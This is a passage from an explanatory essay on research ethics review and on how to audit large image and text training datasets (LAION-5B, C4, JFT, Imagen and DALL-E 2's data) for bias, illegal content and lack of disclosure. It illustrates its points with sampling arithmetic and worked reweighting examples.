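In one project to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic, the researchers realised from examples in the statement template that someone could use their program to design poisons. They consulted policymakers and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate and returned to the panel, which began work on guidance on the misuse of AI in biomedicine. This is a good example of what early review can do, but it comes from the organisers' own account. They report how often risks came up, but not how many projects changed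 or whether researchers kept their promises.

### Lessons from computer security

Computer security researchers have had some of the same arguments, often about harm that occurs during a study. In one notorious case, a University of Minnesota team submitted deliberately flawed code to Linux, the open-source operating system, without its maintainers' consent. A leading security conference accepted the paper in 2021. Two of the field's four top conferences set up research ethics committees in 2022, and a third now has one.

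*Reflection, Education, Consistency* (Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues, 2026) examines how these conferences handle ethics, using 99 calls for papers, 37 review forms, and interviews with ten senior and ten junior researchers. As in machine learning, an ethics committee normally sees only the papers a technical reviewer flags, and interviewees worried that reviewers focused on technical questions miss some papers that should be flagged. One suggested that the committee also examine a random sample of unflagged papers. No machine-learning conference discussed here appears to do this, although it would give the first direct estimate of how many problems reviewers overlook.

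One of the four conferences, USENIX Security, made an ethics section compulsory for every paper in 2025. It rejected more than 20 percent of submissions in the first cycle, mainly because the section was missing. More than half of the interviewees said such sections helped them think about their research, but two junior researchers admitted to copying text from other papers or using a language model to write the section. Hantke and colleagues still recommend a compulsory section with clearly defined exceptions. They compare the danger of overly strict rules to that of password policies so demanding that people reuse passwords.

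Consistency was a problem here as well. One interviewee knew of a paper that one of the four conferences had rejected on ethical grounds and another had accepted. Interviewees liked the idea of a single ethics committee for all four, scoring it 4.0 out of 5 on average, but Hantke and colleagues had told them to ignore feasibility. Several doubted it would be feasible because the conferences have different managers and tight schedules. Adding outside experts, such as philosophers, scored higher (4.6), and USENIX Security had already paired philosophers with technical reviewers in 2025. With only 20 people, the scores are a guide to likely objections but don't measure opinion in the field.

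Interviewees also disagreed about whether ethics committees should advise researchers before a project starts. Three junior researchers wanted this, but at least four senior ones thought the committees had no time for it. Two senior interviewees recalled that researchers had once been able to ask for such advice, but the service closed because few people used it. They suggested this was partly because the researchers who most need an ethics committee may not realize that their work raises an ethical question. Stanford avoids this problem by making ethics review a condition of funding.

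A company that funds its own research has no grant to lose, so Bernstein and colleagues suggest that companies could tie ethics review to other things their researchers need, such as permission to hire staff or interns. Since 2013, Microsoft has run an internal ethics review that considers effects on communities as well as on individual participants. But the company that holds the data decides whether to have such a review and whether to disclose its findings.

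## Why is a very large dataset hard to check for bias even when it is open?

Researchers have struggled to check even datasets that anyone can download. The best-known example is LAION-5B, which developers used to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. LAION, the nonprofit that compiled it, says it has more than 5.85 billion entries. Each entry pairs a caption with a link to an image on the public web, and all the entries come from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. Viewing every image at one per second, day and night, would take about 185 years.

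An auditor has to use samples and software instead. In a typical audit for bias, she chooses a question, finds the people or groups it concerns, samples or scans the data, labels what she finds, compares the result with a reference population and interprets the difference. A few doctors could do all this in a month for the 10,000 photographs of moles in the earlier example, but every step gets harder with billions of items.

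### Choosing a question and finding the people

The question "Is this dataset biased?" is too vague to answer by counting. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) asked a narrower question in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, which studies an earlier LAION dataset of about 400 million captioned images. They asked whether some groups appear unusually often in pictures whose captions contain any of 63 words about crime. Their count does not show how the dataset portrays disabled people, and it misses crime scenes whose captions use other words. Someone reading a small dataset may notice a problem she wasn't looking for, but in a large one this happens mostly when a simple count gives an odd result.

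In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) examined C4, a collection of 365 million English web documents used to train language models. To their surprise, the largest single source of text was Google's patent site. More than a tenth of the patents came from patent offices that require filings in a language other than English, so machines had probably translated many of them.

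Once an auditor has a question, she must find the people it concerns. Girrbach and colleagues had retrieved about 376 million of the images in 2022, and they ran a program to detect people in them, which drew 277 million boxes. They discarded the smallest boxes, in which software could no longer classify gender reliably, and kept 200 million. When a human annotator checked 200 images, 10 percent had a box around something that was not a person, and 7.5 percent had at least one person without a box. If 7.5 percent of all the images had the same problem, the program would have missed people in about 28 million of them.

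Even a much smaller dataset gives uncertain counts. Prabhu and Birhane (2020), in *Large datasets*, examined the standard version of ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images. One program detected 97,678 people in them and another detected 132,201. Prabhu and Birhane then used software to pick out a few suspicious categories, such as "bikini", searched them by hand, and confirmed 62 pornographic or voyeuristic images. They also found racial slurs among the category names in Tiny Images, a set of 79 million pictures, and its creators withdrew the dataset. LAION has captions rather than a fixed list of categories, so an auditor cannot check it by reading through category names.

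LAION's links also stop working over time. For *Unmasking LAION-5B*, Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026) tried about a million links from a cleaned version of the dataset and retrieved 464,161 images, or 46 percent. These contained 79,902 faces large enough to analyse. The researchers give a margin of error of about half a percentage point, but this covers only random sampling error. If shops delete old product photographs sooner than newspapers delete portraits, the surviving images will differ from the lost ones, and a larger sample won't correct the difference. Models trained on the original dataset also learned from images that nobody can now retrieve.

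### How large a sample, and how good a classifier?

Suppose that one item in 10,000 contains some kind of degrading content. In LAION-5B, that would be 585,000 items. If *p* is the share of such items, the chance that a random sample of *n* items includes at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If 1 in 10,000 images contains a certain kind of content, a reviewer must look at about 30,000 randomly chosen images to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one example. One person could do that in a long day, at one image per second. But a single example gives almost no idea of how common the content is or what forms it takes. To collect 100 examples, the reviewer would have to look at about a million images on average. And if she sees none in 30,000, she still can't rule out several hundred thousand examples in the whole dataset.

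Showing that a problem exists takes much less work than measuring it. Birhane and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal datasets*, found images and captions depicting rape, pornography and racist slurs in LAION-400M soon after its release. *Into the LAIONs Den* (2023) continued this work on hateful content in LAION's datasets. Such examples show that the automatic filtering was inadequate, but a developer needs to know how common such content is to tell whether a new filter has halved it.

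The alternative to sampling is to scan everything with a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories. Suppose 100 items in a million are degrading, and the classifier catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It flags 90 degrading items and 9,999 of the other 999,900, so about 0.9 percent of its flags are correct.

Over the whole of LAION-5B, this classifier would produce 59 million flags. A person checking one per second, eight hours a day, would need about eight years to finish. For half of its flags to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag no more than about 9 in every 100,000 harmless items. Because harmful content is so rare, a classifier that performs very well on a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless items can be nearly useless on the real dataset.

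The same search tool can be reliable on one dataset and unreliable on another, and only a manual check will show which. In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) scanned ten large datasets for personal information and other content. Their pattern for phone numbers matched 14.7 million strings in the captions of LAION-5B's English part, but when they checked 100 matches by hand, only seven were phone numbers. In C4, 92 of 100 were correct.

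In one study of C4, interpreting the counts was much harder than computing them. All of the analyses took about 47 hours on one large machine, at an estimated cost of 443 dollars. But in the search for toxic language, a word list flagged 0.01 percent of the documents and a trained classifier flagged 5.75 percent. The word list flagged so few because C4's creators had already deleted pages containing words on a similar list.

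Elazar and colleagues suggest that the classifier caught subtler language. That may be true, but they counted a document as toxic if the classifier flagged any of its sentences. If it wrongly flagged 0.6 percent of harmless sentences, it would flag about 6 percent of harmless ten-sentence documents, so the true share of toxic documents could be far below 5.75 percent.

Duplicates also complicate an audit. About half the captions in the English part of LAION-5B exactly repeat another caption, and a million of them consist of the words "Front Cover". An auditor should count every copy if the developer trains on the duplicates, but count each text once if the developer removes them first, and the two counts may show different biases.

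### The illegal images in LAION-5B

The most serious discovery in LAION-5B was child sexual abuse material (CSAM), reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, December 2023). The investigation relied mainly on hashing, a method that avoids most false alarms. Software reduces each image to a short fingerprint and compares it with fingerprints of images that child-protection organisations have already identified. According to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers did not view the abuse images, and a Canadian child-protection centre confirmed matches where it could.

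The Observatory's summary mentions hundreds of known child sexual abuse images. SiliconANGLE's *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset* (2023) reports more than 1,000 and notes that the researchers checked only part of the dataset. LAION had filtered the dataset for illegal content before releasing it. It took the dataset offline after the discovery and released a new version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024, after checking it against lists from child-protection organisations (LAION, 2024). LAION removed 2,236 links, according to The Decoder's *LAION releases AI dataset Re-LAION-5B purged of links to child abuse images*.

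That is about one entry in 2.6 million. A random sample would have needed nearly eight million images for a 95 percent chance of including one of them, so ordinary sampling would almost certainly have missed them all. Hashing found them because other people had spent years identifying the images, and it can't find an image that nobody has reported. LAION therefore claims only to have removed "known links to suspected CSAM".

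Hashing can find copies of images on a list, but it is of little use against bias because no organisation could keep a list of biased photographs. A single picture of a male surgeon is not biased. The bias lies in how many such pictures there are compared with pictures of female surgeons, so an auditor has to work out who is in each one.

### Who is in the picture?

Datasets seldom record protected attributes, even when a company could ask its customers for them. Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues (2020), in *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand*, interviewed 38 people who worked on or near algorithmic fairness, most of them at technology companies. Almost all said a lack of demographic data was a significant barrier. Companies that gathered their own data usually had age and gender, but few practitioners could use data on race unless they worked in employment, health care or, occasionally,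 finance. One said that people asked where race was whenever the team presented an assessment.

Privacy law explains part of this. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives extra protection to data on race, and legal teams often preferred not to collect such data, even where the law might have allowed it. Some companies also feared that if they measured discrimination and failed to fix it, somebody could use the measurements against them in court. Customers also had doubts. When one social media team asked users for more demographic information, the users wanted to know what the company would then stop showing them.

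Worries about collecting data on people's race or sexuality are reasonable, since the data can do harm if it leaks. But without it, a company can't tell whether its product works worse for some groups. With a scraped dataset, the auditor usually can't ask people for this information, because she doesn't know who they are.

A reviewer can try to guess the race of the people in a dataset. American lenders that are not allowed to ask about race sometimes estimate it from a customer's surname and address, a method the federal consumer finance regulator also uses. But web captions rarely include an address, and a surname alone is weak evidence because people of many backgrounds share names such as Lee.

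Guessing gender and race from faces is no more dependable. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues used two well-known programs, FairFace and DeepFace, which classify gender correctly 94 and 97 percent of the time on their own benchmarks. FairFace estimated that 57 to 61 percent of the LAION faces were male, while DeepFace's estimate was above 70 percent, a gap many times the stated margin of error. White people were the largest group in both sets of results, but women were overrepresented among Black people in one set and underrepresented in the other.

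The same study also found a stereotype of angry men and happy women. It used a score that is 0 if two traits occur together as often as chance predicts and 1 if they overlap as much as possible. The score for men and anger was 0.42. For example, if men made up 60 percent of faces and 10 percent of all faces looked angry, angry men would make up 6 percent of faces by chance and 10 percent at most. A score of 0.42 would mean they made up about 7.7 percent.

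The researchers repeatedly resampled the faces, and this result hardly changed. But resampling can't detect a fault in the program that labels the emotions, which is right about 66 percent of the time on its own test set. If the program tends to label neutral male faces as angry, it would produce the same stereotype from an unbiased dataset. The researchers acknowledge that their tools may be biased and recommend checking the results against human labels.

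Human labels have limits too. Girrbach and colleagues had two people label 648 images, and their agreement on race or ethnicity, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.654. Agreement between the people and the software was almost as high, at 0.638. Better software can't do much about this, because people disagree about the right answer. The labels also record only how someone looks to a stranger, which may not match how that person identifies.

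Some researchers object to classifying people by appearance, even to check a dataset for bias. Prabhu and Birhane used programs that classify gender, but in the same paper they call the practice "scientifically flawed" and open to systematic abuse. Girrbach and colleagues release their gender and race labels only to people who apply and accept conditions. This precaution makes sense because the labels could help someone build a profiling system, but it also makes the audit harder for others to check.

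Text presents similar problems. Dodge and colleagues estimated the dialect of web pages because they considered it infeasible and ethically questionable to identify who wrote them. Modern language models can recognise prejudice that contains no offensive words, but *Evaluating LLMs for Detecting Demographic-Targeted Social Bias* (Majumdar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that they still performed unevenly across demographic categories and had trouble with passages aimed at several groups at once.

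### Compared with whom?

Suppose an auditor somehow gets perfect labels and finds that 75 percent of the nurses in a dataset are women. That is too few compared with a country where 90 percent of nurses are women, but too many compared with an even split. More data won't settle which comparison to use, because that depends on a value judgement about whether an image generator should show the profession as it is or avoid reinforcing the expectation that nurses are women.

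Dominguez-Catena and colleagues compared each racial group's share with an equal share of about 16 percent. White people, at 50 to 60 percent, were far above it. An auditor who instead used the population of a country that is 55 percent White as the baseline would have found no excess. The researchers acknowledge that they treated balance as desirable and that a perfectly balanced dataset may not produce the fairest model.

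English speakers seem a natural reference population for C4. Dodge and colleagues estimated from 175,000 random web addresses that servers in the United States hosted 51.3 percent of the pages. India had 3.4 percent as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria 0.03 percent as many, although both countries have tens of millions of English speakers. Many websites are hosted abroad, so these figures probably understate the contribution of Indian and Nigerian writers. The comparison also assumes that a dataset should represent everyone who speaks English, rather than everyone who publishes in it.

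An auditor can compare part of a dataset with the whole instead of with an outside population. Girrbach and colleagues did this for pictures whose captions contained crime-related words. Men were 57 percent more common in these pictures than in the whole dataset, people who looked Black were 51 percent more common, and people who looked Middle Eastern were about three times as common. People who looked White or East Asian were 22 percent less common.

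This is strong evidence of a skew in the captions, but it has two weaknesses. A caption that mentions murder may refer to a victim or a detective. The researchers also taught their software the racial categories using pictures chosen because their captions named particular countries and related terms. If many of the pictures from the Middle East showed soldiers, the software may have learned to associate uniforms with Middle Eastern people, which would exaggerate the link with crime.

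### Whom the C4 filters removed

C4 is a rare case in which the bias introduced by filtering can be measured. Its creators started from a copy of Common Crawl and deleted every document containing any word on a list of "bad" words. Dodge and colleagues rebuilt the dataset without this step and compared the two versions, using a program that assigns each document to its most likely dialect of English.

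| Dialect, as estimated by software | Share of documents the word list removed | Share of the final dataset |
|---|---|---|
| African American English | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| Other | 7.2% | about 2% |

The list clearly removed much more of some people's writing than of others', but it does not explain most of the shortage of African American English. Without the list, which removed 42 percent of the writing in this dialect, the dialect would still have made up only about 0.11 percent of the dataset. Other filters may have removed more of it, including one that kept only pages a program rated at least 99 percent likely to be in English. The program used to identify dialects was trained on tweets, so it may also have failed to recognise the dialect in longer documents.

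In a sample of 100,000 deleted documents, only 31 percent fell into groups that were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science or law. Documents that mentioned sexual orientation were the most likely to be deleted. The researchers read 50 of those that contained "lesbian" or "gay" and judged 22 percent of the "lesbian" documents and 36 percent of the "gay" ones to be inoffensive or not sexual. This small sample suggests that the list correctly deleted most of these pages, but it also removed discussions of same-sex marriage.

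Dodge and colleagues could study the pages deleted from C4 because its creators had published the scripts that built it, although running the scripts cost thousands of dollars. The researchers recommend that the documentation of a scraped dataset cover what its makers removed as well as what they kept.

### Does a biased dataset produce a biased model?

Bias in a dataset usually carries over to a model to some extent, but models trained on the same dataset can differ greatly in how biased they are. Suppose that 60 percent of the nurses in a dataset are women. A model that reproduces the proportions in its data will draw nurses as women 60 percent of the time, while one that always chooses the likelier option will draw only women. Developers can also change the result by giving some examples more weight or by training the model further to produce a more even mix.

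Girrbach and colleagues made the most thorough attempt so far to measure the connection between bias in the data and bias in models. For each of 2,261 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", they found the images in LAION-400M that had the word in their captions and showed only men or only women. They used the share of women as their measure of bias in the data. They then tested whether CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text, associated each word more closely with pictures of women or of men. They also had two versions of Stable Diffusion generate images for each word and counted the women.

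Words associated more with one sex in the data were mostly associated with the same sex in the models. In a linear fit, bias in the data accounted for 57 to 71 percent of the word-to-word variation in CLIP's bias, depending on the test photographs, and about 64 percent in Stable Diffusion's.

The figure of 60 to 70 percent measures how well an auditor could use the data to predict which words the model will treat as male or female, not how much of the bias comes from the data. Suppose a model doubled every skew, so that words with 55, 60 and 70 percent men in the data produced images with 60, 70 and 90 percent men. A straight line would predict the model's bias perfectly, although half of each skew in the images would come from the model. The figure is still impressive as a measure of prediction, and it gives developers a good reason to look at the data. The researchers couldn't reach a conclusion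 about race because too few of the words appeared with pictures of people who weren't White.

Evidence from language models is weaker. Dodge and colleagues tested a model descended from one trained on C4. They gave it 294,000 questions that required choosing between people from two ethnic groups, such as which of two women was a bad driver. The model favoured Jewish people and disfavoured Arabs. In C4, 73.2 percent of the emotionally charged words near "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7 percent near "Arab". This suggests that C4 may have contributed to the model's bias, but the model had received further training on other data, and the researchers say they have not shown that one bias caused the other.

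Some kinds of bias also affect results more than others. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues cite earlier work on programs that recognise facial expressions, in which stereotyped links between gender and emotion strongly influenced the results, while unequal numbers of men and women had only modest effects.

To prove that a skew in the data causes a skew in the model, researchers would have to train the same model twice, once on the original dataset and once on a rebalanced version, and compare the results. This would take a great deal of computing and a copy of the data. Girrbach and colleagues leave experiments with rebalanced data to future work.

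## What changes when the dataset is proprietary?

The audits of LAION and C4 were difficult, but anyone who doubts their results can get the data, or what survives of it, and repeat the analysis. An outsider can't do this with a proprietary dataset because she can't see the items, their source websites, the company's filtering rules, or its instructions to annotators. If the authors state in a checklist that they inspected the data and found no serious bias, she can't check whether that is true.

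Missing data are harder to replace than missing code, which a competent programmer can often rewrite from a paper's description. *RECLAIM* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can reproduce the claims of machine-learning papers, grades papers by what their authors released. It grades a paper without its code or trained model as "Hard", but one that lacks only its dataset as "Artifact-Blocked", unless the dataset is a standard public one such as ImageNet.

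Authors seldom share proprietary data voluntarily, at least in the one small field that *Investigating Reproducibility in Deep Learning-Based Software Fault Prediction* (2024) covers. Of the 56 papers it reviews, 17 used new proprietary datasets, and only one of those 17 made its data available.

NeurIPS accepts papers based on closed data. It asks for "some reasonable avenue for reproducibility" in its checklist guidance, which is reprinted in *THEIA* (2026), a paper on a dataset of circuit layouts. Researchers who present a new model should offer either access to it or a way to rebuild it, such as instructions for constructing the dataset. If this is "tricky", they may describe whatever they can provide. In 2022, the conference gave an award to a paper that offered neither the model nor most of its data.

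### Imagen at NeurIPS 2022

*Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (Saharia, Chan and colleagues, 2022) introduced Imagen, a Google program that generates images from written descriptions. Saharia and colleagues report that they trained it on about 460 million captioned images from internal datasets and about 400 million from LAION-400M, so slightly more than half of the training data was internal. The paper received an Outstanding Paper award at NeurIPS 2022.

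The paper describes the internal data only briefly. An early version states that "a subset" of the training data was filtered for pornography and toxic language. The final version identifies the filtered data as 400 million examples from FIT400M, a cleaned version of a larger collection of web images and their descriptions. If FIT400M is part of the 460 million internal pairs, about 60 million pairs still have no named source. The paper does not give the filters' rules, the share of images removed or the number of people shown.

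The Imagen paper was more candid about LAION-400M than about Google's internal data. Outsiders had already found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes in LAION-400M, and the paper cited their audit both as one reason Imagen was unsuitable for public use and as evidence of the value of auditing datasets. Nobody outside Google could audit the internal half of the training data, so the lack of reported problems there is not evidence that it was cleaner, though it may have been.

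On bias in the model itself, the authors reported that in "small scale internal assessments" Imagen tended to draw people with lighter skin and to follow Western gender stereotypes when depicting different professions. They gave no figures and left a thorough analysis to future work. They did measure how leaving out pictures of people affected the ratings of the model's images. When raters compared generated images with real photographs, they chose Imagen's as the more realistic about 39 percent of the time, or 44 percent when pictures of people were left out (50 percent would mean no preference). Raters also judged how well the images matched their captions, and leaving out people made little difference to these scores (91.4 out of 100 with them, 92.1 without). Imagen's people evidently looked less real than its other subjects, but neither test compared images of different groups of people.

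Google Research's *Imagen* team released neither the code nor a public demonstration. On the project's website, they cited the potential for misuse and the risk of harmful stereotypes. The decision was cautious and defensible, but it meant that outsiders, who couldn't check the data for bias, couldn't test the model for it either.

| What the authors reported | What a reviewer could confirm |
|---|---|
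| About 460 million internal pairs and 400 million from LAION-400M | The existence and size of LAION-400M, but nothing about the internal pairs |
| Filters for pornography and toxic language in FIT400M | Nothing, without the filters or a sample of the images |
| Offensive content in LAION-400M | All of it, from the published audit or the data |
| A tendency towards lighter skin and gender stereotypes | Nothing, without figures or access to the model |
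| Less realistic pictures of people | The design of the test, but not the ratings |

The authors also completed the checklist that NeurIPS used at the time. They answered "No" to whether they had included the code, data and instructions needed to reproduce their main results. They answered "Yes" on consent because the paper discusses the *lack* of consent from people in scraped data. That answer was honest, but anyone who counted the "Yes" boxes would have misunderstood it. They also answered "Yes" on licences and referred readers to the paper's limitations section for the licence of the public data, but that section doesn't mention one. A reviewer could have noticed this without access to Google's data, yet the answer is still in the published version.

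### The JFT collections

Google's JFT image collections, which the company has never released, are a larger problem because so many papers depend on them. The two best-known versions, JFT-300M and JFT-3B, contain roughly 300 million and 3 billion images. Google's researchers have used JFT for years, including in the 2020 paper that introduced the Vision Transformer, now a common design for image-recognition models.

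An ethics reviewer at NeurIPS 2021 excused a paper's use of JFT partly because the datasets were reasonably well established. But a dataset can become familiar through repeated citation without anyone outside the company learning what it contains. Outsiders found the racial slurs in Tiny Images, but if JFT had a similar fault, only Google's staff could discover it. Secrecy also makes the science harder to judge. When a new design trained on JFT beats an older one trained on ImageNet, other researchers can't easily tell how much of the improvement came from the extra images.

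### The pictures of women missing from DALL-E 2's data

In 2022, OpenAI described a fault that only the holder of a dataset could have traced. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, the company trained the image generator on hundreds of millions of captioned images from the internet, after using classifiers to remove violent and sexual ones. It set the classifiers to catch nearly all such images, even if they also removed many harmless ones, because it is easier to teach a model something new later than to make it forget. They removed about 5 percent of the dataset, mostly images that did not break OpenAI's content policy.

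OpenAI tested the filters by training two versions of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, one on the original data and one on the filtered data. The second version generated less explicit material, as intended. But for the prompt "a ceo", it generated images of almost only men, whereas men had been a smaller majority in the first version's images.

OpenAI then compared how often certain words appeared in the captions before and after filtering. The filters had reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14 percent and of "man" by only 6 percent. If the words had been equally common at first, the share of "woman" among the two would have fallen from 50 percent to

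0.86 / (0.86 + 0.94) ≈ 47.8 percent.

This shift is small compared with the change in the pictures of chief executives. The filters may have removed far more women in some contexts than in others, or the model may have exaggerated a modest skew. The word counts can't be used to tell these explanations apart. They are also an indirect measure, since many captions for pictures of women don't contain the word "woman".

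OpenAI suggested two causes. The original dataset may have shown women in sexualized contexts more often than men, in which case even a perfectly accurate filter would remove more images of women. The classifiers may also have been biased and misclassified ordinary pictures of women as sexual. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*, on the next version of the generator, repeats both explanations.

To correct the skew, OpenAI gave some of the remaining images more weight in training. In its own example, a dataset has equal numbers of cats and dogs, and a filter removes half of the cats and three quarters of the dogs. Two cats remain for every dog, so counting each dog twice restores the balance. Real images are harder to sort into categories, so OpenAI trained another classifier to guess whether an image came from the original or the filtered dataset, using equal samples of each. If *p* is the estimated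 probability that an image came from the original dataset, its weight is

*w* = *p* / (1 − *p*).

This ratio estimates how much more common that kind of image was before filtering. Dogs made up half of the original data and a third of the filtered data, so *p* is 0.6 and the weight is 1.5. The weight for cats is 0.75, so a dog image again counts twice as much as a cat image.

The classifier had to be fairly crude for this to work. If it had learned the filters' exact rule, it would have classified every remaining image as having passed and given them all the same weight, which would have corrected nothing. A cruder classifier picks up broad categories that the filters affected, such as pictures of women.

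After reweighting, one of the words "man" and "woman" was 1 percent below its original frequency and the other was 1 percent above. OpenAI's post switches the order of the two words, so it isn't clear which one rose, but the gap had shrunk from eight percentage points to two. The method reduced the changes for most, but not all, of the words OpenAI checked. It was meant only to undo the effect of the filters and did not address bias in the original dataset.

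OpenAI's computers counted the words in a few minutes. An outsider could have noticed that the finished model produced too many images of male executives, but to show that the filters were the cause, she would also have needed the unfiltered data. Researchers were able to rebuild that data for C4. OpenAI deserves credit for reporting a fault in its own work, but it also chose which words to count, and someone else might have started with "hijab" or "wheelchair".

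OpenAI later tried to make DALL·E 2's images more diverse when a prompt such as "firefighter" doesn't specify race or gender. OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* reports that, in an internal evaluation, users became 12 times as likely to say the images included people of diverse backgrounds. The starting rate isn't given, so this could be a rise from 1 to 12 percent or from 8 to 96 percent. The change also didn't affect the training data, so more diverse images were not evidence of a better dataset.

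### Are there good reasons for secrecy?

Companies keep datasets private for several reasons, most of which don't rule out a controlled inspection. The examiner works on the company's computers under a duty of confidentiality and takes away only the results that both sides have agreed on.

One reason companies withhold datasets is that a dataset can be a trade secret. Collecting, licensing and cleaning data costs a lot of money, and a competitor with full details of the dataset could skip much of the work. That is a good reason not to publish the dataset, but a count of the women in pictures captioned "surgeon" would hardly help a competitor, so trade secrecy is a poor reason to withhold it. A controlled inspection would address the concern as long as the examiner had no ties to a rival company.

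Companies' fear of copyright suits is harder to accommodate. A list of sources would help writers and artists discover that a company had copied their work, and the resulting claims can be enormous. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) notes that Anthropic settled one case for 1.5 billion dollars. Secrecy arguably protects the company at artists' expense, because they can't enforce their rights against copying they don't know about. But even a company that has acted lawfully may want to avoid the cost of proving it. An examiner who studied only bias could leave individual works out of her report, but the company might worry that a court would demand her notes. Artists also couldn't learn from such a report whether their work had been copied. Conference rules do little for them either. Under ICML's *Publication Ethics*, authors should acknowledge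 and address copyrighted material in their datasets, but they don't have to list the works.

Privacy is the best argument against publishing a dataset. A company that released its users' private photographs would do far more harm than any audit could justify. But this argument applies only to the photographs, not to the filters' rules or the annotators' instructions. Secrecy also doesn't fully protect the people in the data, since a model can reproduce its training images. OpenAI tested a predecessor of DALL-E 2 with 50,000 prompts from the model's training data, and a few hundred of the results duplicated training images. The company then removed near-duplicates, which made up almost a quarter of the dataset, and found no more copies when it repeated the test. An inspection would protect privacy well if the examiner reported only totals and left out very small ones, because a count of one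 deaf surgeon in a small town could identify her.

Finally, companies can cite the risk of misuse as a reason to keep datasets private. LAION-5B contained links to illegal images of children, and anyone who downloaded the dataset had those links. Openness caused this harm, although it also allowed outsiders to find the problem. A company could restrict access to dangerous material without hiding everything else, and no images would leave its computers during an inspection. Some dangers also come from the model rather than the data. The Imagen paper raised the concern that people would use the program for harassment and misinformation, which is a reason to withhold the program but not to prevent an examiner from counting the faces in its training data.

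### How much do developers disclose?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on what they disclose about their leading foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products are built. Its newest edition, from December 2025, covers 13 companies and has 100 indicators, each worth one point. Twenty indicators concern training data, including the five largest sources of each type, the filtering methods, the instructions to people who produce new data, and whether a third party has direct access to the dataset. These 20 are among 34 "upstream" indicators, which also cover computing power, methods and cost.

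| Part of the Index | Indicators | Mean score | Median | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream: data and other resources | 34 | 9.2 | 6 | 0 | 34 |
| Model: properties, risks and release | 30 | 13.8 | 13 | 5 | 28 |
| Downstream: use and effects | 36 | 17.8 | 18 | 7 | 33 |

Companies met 27 percent of the upstream indicators on average, compared with nearly half of those in the other two groups of indicators. Midjourney and Mistral met no upstream indicators. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI met at most three each, so each met at most three of the 20 upstream indicators on data. Stanford CRFM, the research centre behind the Index, reports in its summary *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) that companies tended to score poorly both on how they acquire data and on the properties of those data.

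IBM is the main exception. Its total of 95 equals the sum of the highest scores in the three groups of indicators, so it must have met all 34 upstream indicators. A commercial developer can evidently disclose a great deal about its data, although IBM's approach may not suit every company. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses, including IBM, earned about five times as many upstream points on average as the rest, perhaps because their customers ask more questions. A company can also earn a point without making the information public. If a contract forbids a disclosure, Wan and colleagues generally give the point to a company that explains the restriction clearly.

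The average score on the Index fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but this exaggerates the decline in openness. The researchers made the Index stricter, with 55 new indicators and only nine unchanged ones, and they added four companies that all scored below average. The fall in cooperation is easier to interpret. In 2024, 14 of the 19 companies contacted agreed to submit a report, but in 2025 only seven of 23 did.

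Even a perfect score would not show whether the data are biased. The indicators on the make-up of the data deal with languages and subject areas, and none of the 20 covers which groups of people appear in the data or how the data portray them.

Companies that let anyone download a model may still not disclose its data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examines sixteen notable "open" releases and finds that none came with the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains a widely used definition of open-source software. Mozilla also describes a Swiss public consortium that released its model with the data and training code, so full disclosure is possible, at least with public money.

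### What can a datasheet do if nobody can test it?

A datasheet is supposed to give outsiders much of this information in one place. NeurIPS lists datasheets among its recommended templates and expects "concrete evidence or examples" for any claim that a dataset is diverse. If the dataset is closed, the people making that claim also supply the evidence for it.

Suppose the photo-sharing company from the earlier example reports in its datasheet that 48 percent of the faces in its 40 million photographs are women's. Such figures can vary with the program used to produce them. Two well-known programs gave estimates of the share of men among the same LAION faces that differed by around ten percentage points or more. A reviewer can't judge the company's figure unless the datasheet also gives the program, the sample size and the error rate in a manual check. With those details, she can at least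 tell whether the method could support the figure.

An untested datasheet still has some uses. Its authors have to count things they might otherwise have ignored. They also make definite, dated claims that a court, an inspector or a former employee may later compare with the data, which makes lying riskier. The company could also publish a hash of the dataset, a short fingerprint computed from its contents. An inspector could then confirm that she had received the files the datasheet describes, but not that the company had trained its model on them.

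Even an accurate datasheet can mislead readers. If OpenAI had written one for DALL-E 2's training data before it counted the captions, the datasheet would have correctly listed the sexual-content filter as a safety measure. Readers could not have learned from it that the filter removed images of women more often than images of men, because OpenAI didn't know that yet.

### Are open replicas a fair substitute?

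Researchers who can't study a closed dataset can build a similar public one. Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021) built *LAION-400M* because no public dataset was on the scale of the one OpenAI had used to train CLIP. Their dataset allowed outsiders to measure how stereotypes in captions relate to stereotypes in models, which they could not have done with Google's private JFT dataset.

For general questions of this kind, a replica is a good substitute, and in one respect it is better than the original, because other researchers can repeat the work. Some lessons probably carry over to closed datasets also drawn from the web. For example, filters against offensive material removed more material about some groups than about others in both C4 and DALL-E 2's data, even though C4's filter was a list of words and DALL-E 2's was a set of image classifiers.

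A replica can't confirm a claim about a particular closed dataset. JFT's images may come from different websites and years than LAION's, and Google may have filtered them by different rules. An audit of LAION wouldn't show these differences, so using its results as an estimate for JFT could make Google's dataset look better or worse than it is.

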